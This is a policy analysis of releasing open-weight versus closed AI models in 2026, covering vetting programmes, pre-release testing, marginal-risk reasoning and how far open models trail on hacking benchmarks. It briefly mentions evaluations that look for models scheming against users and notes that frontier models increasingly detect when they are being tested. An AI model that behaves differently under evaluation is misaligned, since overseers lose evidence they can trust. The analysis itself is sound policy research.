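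OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to security researchers, governments and companies that it has vetted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive in June.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

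Z.ai tried to combine early access for defenders with open weights. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Baptista and Chen, who reported the story, say Z.ai had already added safeguards, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

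Z.ai used the two weeks for further safety evaluation with selected security partners, who could use the model only in controlled environments. It also invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code, and opened a website disclosing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, gives the date as 25 August, which would shorten the hold to 11 days.

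*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could vet only the people who used the model through its own service. Its licence requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a Z.ai security review before offering the model to others as a service. But these companies are unlikely to launch anonymous attacks, and everyone else can download the weights without a review.

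A temporary hold therefore helps only if, before it ends, it reveals something that changes the decision to publish or gives defenders time to make repairs. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date before it finished the evaluation, so probably only an alarming result would have changed the plan. Two weeks is also very little time for repairs, since maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and users still have to install the patch.

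The drawbacks of a hold also end when the hold does. From late August, a small security company with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.3 without asking anyone's permission. Vetting, by contrast, shuts out every legitimate user who is refused or never applies, for as long as the developer keeps the restrictions.

### Defenders outside the programmes

Speaking for those users, Z.ai objects to vetting. It argues that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. The early numbers support this complaint. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported, and by early June just over 200 had it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached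 at most about one in a thousand of them, starting with some of the richest companies in the world.

Being outside such a programme can hamper defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, safeguards on leading American models blocked the company from using them to investigate, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Restrictions can also make it harder to prepare for attacks. One open-source security researcher told Axios that studying the best American models shows which kinds of attack are coming, and worried that defenders without access would be unprepared as Chinese models improved.

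Anthropic has, in effect, responded by giving more people access. Since October its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access. Individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers, can apply for the lowest level. It includes Mythos models and covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individual applicants need a paid account and a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organisations can apply for the two higher levels, which allow authorised attacks on their own systems and, at the top level, on critical infrastructure. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

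Supporters of vetting can also argue that maintainers can benefit from a model without having access to it. Anyone who installs the repaired version of OpenBSD is safer, whoever found the flaw. Many open-source projects lack people to check reports and write patches, so giving every maintainer a model that finds more bugs could add to the backlog, unless the model also writes patches they can trust. Publishing the weights would give the model to defenders whom vetting misses, but also to attackers at the same time.

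This is a good answer to the complaint about exclusion, at least since October, but a weaker one to the complaint about power. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Security firms can't yet apply for approval to sell products in which customers prompt the model directly, although Anthropic sells its own code-scanning tool. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government, which is awkward for an electricity company in a country on bad terms with that government.

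In 2021, when the worry was mainly about outside auditors, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access during a staged release. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best suited to host large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but under its October rules Anthropic still decides who gets in.

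## The case for deciding each release by testing

Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and Z.ai decided how long to hold back GLM-5.3. Some people would rather base such decisions on tests required for every highly capable model before release. They oppose making either openness or closure the default for these models because they think the right choice varies by model. Dario Amodei made this case in the July 2026 post explaining why Anthropic had not signed the industry letter.

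### Amodei's proposal

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, because they are useful to many people and cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He also thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would not reach the dangerous users, since someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. In the post for Anthropic, he proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, alongside curbs on chip sales and large-scale distillation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. He welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those built by startups and universities.

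He suspects that open-weight models carry more risk than closed ones, but he doesn't want the rules to be based on that assumption. Testing should establish whether a particular open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk.

Amodei accepts most of the letter's economic case and agrees that governments should deal with abusive distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures. He disputes its claims that openness necessarily helps safeguards and defenders. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories also value evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and their letter would not require developers to test a model before publishing it. Amodei doesn't want to wait for harm to be demonstrated, because he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defending against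 it would take years.

Testing can settle only part of that disagreement. Experts can measure how much a model helps a person plan dangerous laboratory work, but no test of a model will show how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine, so someone still has to judge how well the world would cope.

Amodei's post also doesn't say who would run the tests, what would count as failure, or what would happen to a model that failed. American politicians have started to address these questions. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September for national rules that include independent assessment and evaluation before deployment. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block a release.

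*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House had meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

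### Marginal risk and what to compare with

A test score means little without something to compare it with. Most developers now ask how much a release would add to the danger that already exists, which they call its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with everything else available to them, while absolute risk is the total. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of marginal risk standard in this debate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is easier to measure. Nobody has good data on the total probability of a rare catastrophe, but researchers can compare what people achieve with and without a particular model.

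The result of a test depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose researchers ask volunteers to attempt 100 tasks that would be useful in a cyberattack (all the numbers are invented). The volunteers complete 20 with a search engine and 55 with the best model already available for download. They could complete 70 with a stronger closed model, but its filters block so many requests that they complete only 40. A developer now wants to publish a model that lets them complete 58.

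The new model adds 38 tasks compared with the search engine, but only three compared with the existing download. The marginal figure for this release is three, because the fair comparison is with the best option an attacker can really use. Comparing the new model with the closed model's full ability of 70 makes it seem to add nothing, which is misleading because the filters stop attackers from using most of that ability. The figure of 38 is still useful as a measure of how far AI as a whole has raised the danger since people had only search engines.

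Developers use different baselines to assess marginal risk. In 2025 Amazon compared its models with public research and tools such as internet search, while Microsoft included the open-weight models then available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they meant. Two companies could therefore both report a small marginal risk while measuring it against quite different baselines.

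Even a well-chosen baseline can make a release look safer than it is. Subtracting the existing model's risk assumes that attackers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The difficulty of switching could matter a great deal for open weights. A new model that scores no higher than the existing one may still put the ability within reach of many more people if it runs on a single machine and the existing one needs a rack of expensive chips.

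The developer Thinking Machines allowed for some of this when it assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by the company and four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for signs that the model might scheme against its users. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, because it did not expect trained refusals to last once the weights were public. These versions did no better on dangerous tasks than open-weight models that were already available. The company considered whether Inkling would make a dangerous ability easier to use, and concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk.

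That is a reasonable way to judge a model behind the frontier, and more thorough than the testing many releases get. OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss in 2025, after a study of what the model could do in the worst case. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that a comparison with existing models is "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Every such release also adds to what the next developer can treat as already available.

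### Many small steps

Suppose the tools people had before modern AI score 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that a score above 47 is unacceptable in a model anyone can download. Regulators, however, compare each new model only with the last one and allow a rise of up to three points. Five developers then publish models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the one before.

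| Release | Score | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start | Within the fixed limit of 47? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 48 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 10 | No |

All five models pass the marginal test, but the danger has risen by ten points and the regulators never had grounds to object. If they cut the allowance to one point, developers could reach the same score with ten smaller releases. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this complaint and adds that competition speeds up the process, because ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%.

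A reader replied with an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, and whoever gets there first determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is then about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. Each of the three could therefore truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points to the risk. When several companies could each cause the same harm, their marginal risks can all be small and add up to far less than the total risk.

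Company policies can make this worse. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival, but the least careful company could still end up setting the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

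For these reasons, many researchers want an absolute limit as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advised companies and regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk. In the example, a limit of 47 would have stopped the fourth release.

An absolute limit doesn't work well alone, either. Suppose the fourth developer ignores it and publishes, and a fifth then wants to publish a model that also scores 48. Blocking the fifth model would deprive users of its benefits and make almost nobody safer. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies may find a fixed standard hard to sustain when rivals don't follow it. The marginal figure shows what stopping one release would achieve, while the absolute figure shows whether the overall danger has become too high. If it has, the sensible response is to reduce it, for example by strengthening defences, rather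 than treat the new level as normal.

### Two proposals for tiered release

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues proposed matching a model's openness to how safe its developer could show it to be. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published a more detailed scheme, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biology.

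| | Özcan and colleagues | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter treatment | A frontier model exceeds safety thresholds | A model crosses a yellow or red line, or an attacker could push it across one by fine-tuning |
| Who sets the thresholds | Government AI safety institutes, with specialists in fields such as biosecurity | The developer, guided by the framework |
| Who tests | Safety institutes and other evaluators, with developers following their standards | The developer, plus outside auditors for models beyond the closed frontier |
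| What happens on failure | Only vetted researchers get a download, or people use the model in a controlled environment; some models may never be open | Yellow: staged release, vetted access or an API; red: the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model |

Tse and colleagues discuss in more detail how open weights change testing. A closed developer can test its model with filters and monitoring in place, because customers will use it that way. An open developer has to test what a well-equipped team could do with the weights, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for users who couldn't do that work themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open weights, so a model could qualify for release through an API but not as a download. They also want developers to test again after any important change in training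 or in the tools a model can use, and to check periodically whether small increases in capability have added up to a large one.

Their rule for crossing a threshold is looser. They weigh a model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions in which it will run against society's capacity to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending on the strength of defences. This makes sense for a single country, but Tse and colleagues don't explain whose resilience should count when a public download reaches every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

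The larger weakness is that the developer assigns its own model to a zone. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Outsiders might well have approved that release too, but a company that makes money from a quick launch has a reason to choose green over yellow. Özcan and colleagues would give public institutes more of the responsibility, though they acknowledged that these institutes had very different priorities and that the future of the American one was uncertain.

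Neither proposal is legally binding or sets a numerical threshold that would stop a release. Both would be better suited to a regulator of the kind Congress is considering than to a company acting alone, because a regulator could choose the testers and enforce the result.

### The burden on open developers

AI Frontiers' complaint that equal rules weigh more heavily on open developers also applies to testing. Laws often exempt cheap or small models, which helps most open developers. But an open developer near the frontier whose model crosses the threshold, as some have in the European Union, suddenly faces obligations written with closed companies in mind.

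Testing may also cost open developers more, because their tests have to include worst-case fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that such tests need a lot of computing, which makes it especially hard to check thousands of models. Exempting models well below the frontier would remove the need to test most of them. For the rest, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that regulators choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Regulators can't yet do this with much confidence, because researchers seldom record both what a test costs and how much it reveals.

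A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. Even AI Frontiers calls a duty to obtain outside evaluations "relatively straightforward". Failing a test is a much bigger burden, especially for open developers. A closed developer whose model fails can add a filter and launch a month later, while an open developer may be unable to publish the weights at all. Testing rules would therefore hold back more open models than closed ones, even if the testers were perfectly fair. Most of that difference arises because developers can't control a model once it has been downloaded, but the rule Amodei supports would still suit his own company better than its open-weight competitors.

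### Thresholds and unclear results

Critics are right that today's thresholds involve a lot of guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Governments do quantify harm. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. But nobody knows how to convert a score on a hacking test into the probability of such an event.

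Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests could not show that an AI system was safe, and that no amount of investment was likely to change this soon. Zhang reports that in the same month Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

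Developers would still have to guess without formal thresholds. A developer that publishes a model has decided that the danger is low enough, whether or not it wrote down a limit, and other people can at least criticise a written limit. Uncertainty is also a reason to leave a wider margin for decisions that nobody can reverse. In the example of the five releases, a developer offering an API might accept a score of 47, because it can tighten its filters if the test turns out to be wrong. A developer publishing weights might set its limit at 45, which would rule out the third model as well as the fourth and fifth.

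Release decisions are harder when test results are unclear, which may soon be the usual outcome for the most capable models. AI Frontiers would still publish the model, whereas Özcan and colleagues would do so only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks, so identical results could lead to opposite decisions. A testing law that doesn't specify who has to prove what would leave this choice to whoever runs the regulator. For models near a danger threshold, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. Well below the threshold, that argument is much weaker, and AI Frontiers' presumption in favour of publishing is the better rule.

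### Testing across borders

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would suffer from an AI-assisted pandemic too. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is modest evidence for his view, since a leading Chinese developer has now endorsed worst-case testing and suspending releases that cross a red line. But Z.ai can drop the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind any other Chinese company.

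National testing still has some value without an agreement. A government institute can download a foreign open-weight model on the day of its release, fine-tune it and warn hospitals or software companies about what it can do. The warning helps them prepare, though attackers also have the weights by then. Testing can prevent a dangerous release only if someone with authority over the developer sees the results beforehand and is willing to act on them.

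## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Regulators estimating marginal risk and start-ups choosing a model both need to know how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Several groups now measure this gap, and most of their 2026 estimates fall between two and seven months. The estimates differ largely because the groups tested different things and calculated the gap in different ways.

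### Months and points

There are two common ways to state the gap. The time lag is how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current score. The score gap is how many points separate the best open and closed models on a given day.

Anyone can work out both from a table published by the research group Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. The scale is arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

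Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, falls just short of that at 150.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45, which makes it the first closed model at or above K2.6's level. Google released it on 18 November 2025, so the time lag is:

18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months

Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The score gap is then:

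159.35 − 151.60 = 7.75 points

When K2.6 appeared, it trailed the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 6.13 points, with GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73. OpenAI's later release widened that gap by more than a quarter but lengthened K2.6's time lag by only three days.

Small errors in a score can change the time lag substantially. If K2.6 had scored 1.4 points lower, GPT-5 Pro would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been 195 days instead of 153. Epoch's 90% interval for K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159, so an error of that size is quite possible.

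### Epoch's overall estimates

Epoch therefore averaged over many days and allowed for uncertainty in the scores. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated all the scores. It treated the leading model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

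Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The 5% rule favors open models, because a model can count as matching a closed one while losing up to 95% of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. By this rough check, the stricter estimate fits better than the headline one.

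In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the score gap at about 7 points. The later estimate of the lag is one month longer, but this is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier figure averages almost three years of releases and the later one only five months.

### The lag since the summer

Later measurements suggest that the overall gap was slightly smaller in the second half of 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, put the difference on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September. It also used data from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On that measure, open models trailed by about 4.4 months. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months,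 compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimate, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. The best closed model on that date, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

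An open model's lag is therefore smallest on release day, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka's release-day figures also vary a good deal. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. An organisation that will not use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months, roughly twice that of an organisation that will.

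Extending a trend line for the lag can mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line in June to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on about 3 December 2026. The forecast was partly a joke, since the post went on to show that the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was three months by Raschka's measure.

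### Hacking skills

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

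In the first of the study's two parts, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required more than ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

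In the second part, models attacked simulated computer networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

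Open models therefore seem further behind on long attacks than on short exercises. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The networks had no human defenders or security software, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

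The open models were much cheaper to run. AISI estimated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full network run (100 million tokens) | about $85 | about $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| One short task, GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6 | | $15.17 | $6.12 | |
| One short task, V4-Pro against Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | | | $0.28 |

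The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI capped tokens rather than spending, so the lag it reports does not reflect these savings. Someone with $85 could pay for one network run with Opus or about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds, but probably not when it stalls at the same step every time.

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came out in August. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

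Researchers at Anthropic were more struck by how close GLM-5.3 was to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities to build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview had. Z.ai published its weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's finding and Epoch's can both be true, since a model may be able to do the same kinds of tasks as a stronger one but succeed less often. Anthropic sells a competing product, which is a reason to give Epoch's figure more weight.

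### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time as AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

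CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models with a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a model 400 points better has ten times the odds, or about a 91% chance. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it also compresses very uneven results into one number. GLM-5.2's scores on individual tests, in per cent, show how uneven they were:

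| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Hard school maths | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
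| ExploitBench | Building attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the maths and science tests there is almost no gap, mainly because every model scores too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. Closed models had improved so fast in the spring that a four-month lag meant a large gap in scores. The time lag shows how long defenders have had to prepare, but the score gap is a better guide to what a user gives up today by choosing the open model.

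### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different skills. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Z.ai's own comparison, it trailed both models on ExploitBench. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure the construction of exploits, so one would expect it to show a longer lag. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

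Developers can also train a model on many practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score faster than its general ability. Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, and says its estimates may understate the gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a program-translation test that CAISI wrote and never published. One test can't prove that training for public benchmarks was the cause, since GLM-5.2 might just be bad at translating programs. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored about the same, and closed models had a much larger lead on PortBench than on the public coding test.

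Closed labs also keep some of their models private, and Raschka counts only publicly available ones. Ergo matched the score of Fable 5, released in June, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 63 days before that release. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well, Ergo trailed the best closed model, public or private, by about eight months rather than six. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider whether long safety testing makes open models look closer than they are. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. But OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, so they doubt that such delays explain why open models now catch up faster.

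The tester's choices also matter, because a model often does better with the right instructions, software and settings, and finding them takes work. For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, a drop larger than its gap to the best closed model on those tests. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, as a determined user presumably would, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

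Safeguards can distort the comparison in the other direction. CAISI tested closed models with their outer filters switched off to see what the models themselves could do. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as ordinary customers receive them, including fallbacks. CAISI's method is better for comparing the models, while Artificial Analysis's is better for comparing what the public can use. If fallbacks lower a closed model's score, part of the open models' apparent catching up is due to the closed model's filters.

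Assessments of Kimi K3 differ. Moonshot, its developer, ranked it below Fable 5, and Raschka put it 95 days behind at release. Cloutier and colleagues say it may score higher than Fable 5 on four newer benchmarks of agents' work. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real tasks.

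### Whether closed labs will pull ahead

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. His first reason, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that closed labs have much more computing power for training and research. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, particularly for office workers who bring them a new kind of problem every day.

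His most specific reason concerns reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly improve models by having them practise realistic tasks, and the best source of these is people using the product. Anthropic and OpenAI can see from millions of sessions in tools such as Claude Code and Codex which tasks matter and where their models fail, and they could train directly on that feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines gets little such feedback.

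In mid-2026, Lambert also predicted that Chinese open-weight labs could have trouble raising money as soon as later that year, and that the effects would begin to appear in their models three to nine months afterwards.

The evidence so far is mostly against Lambert, as he admits. He finds it surprising that the leading closed models did not extend their lead between mid-2025 and mid-2026 despite their advantage in computing. He thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but does not explain their success, and that new rules against it would not decide the outcome. In August, when Z.ai's relatively small GLM-5.3 matched the leading public American models, he wrote in *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* that the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its work. There was no sign of a slowdown in the autumn either, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release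 than K3 had been.

Cloutier and colleagues give the most optimistic history of open models. They divide the field into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. That is a generous reading of so few cases, and by GLM-5.2's figure the time has fallen only about 30% since the reasoning era.

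Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average in this era. At that rate, they had time to release almost three more while K2.6 was catching up with Opus 4.5. The same history suggests that the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough and the others then work out how it was done. A small gap late in a cycle is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap will be after the next breakthrough.

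Benchmarks can't fully settle the argument with Lambert, because part of his claim is that closed models are better in ways benchmarks miss. Private tests such as PortBench support him, and so does the preference for Fable at Cloutier's firm. Developers' preference for K3's front-end code in blind comparisons is evidence against him. Customers' choices over the next year will probably be more informative than another public leaderboard, although price and habit also affect those choices.

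### What these gaps show about users

All these measurements mainly compare models as their developers released them. AISI and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as published, without fine-tuning, and Raschka's chart compares one company's releases with another's. When the lag shrinks because Moonshot replaces K3 with K3.1 Pro, Moonshot made the improvement, so the smaller lag isn't evidence that a clinic or a hobbyist can close the gap.

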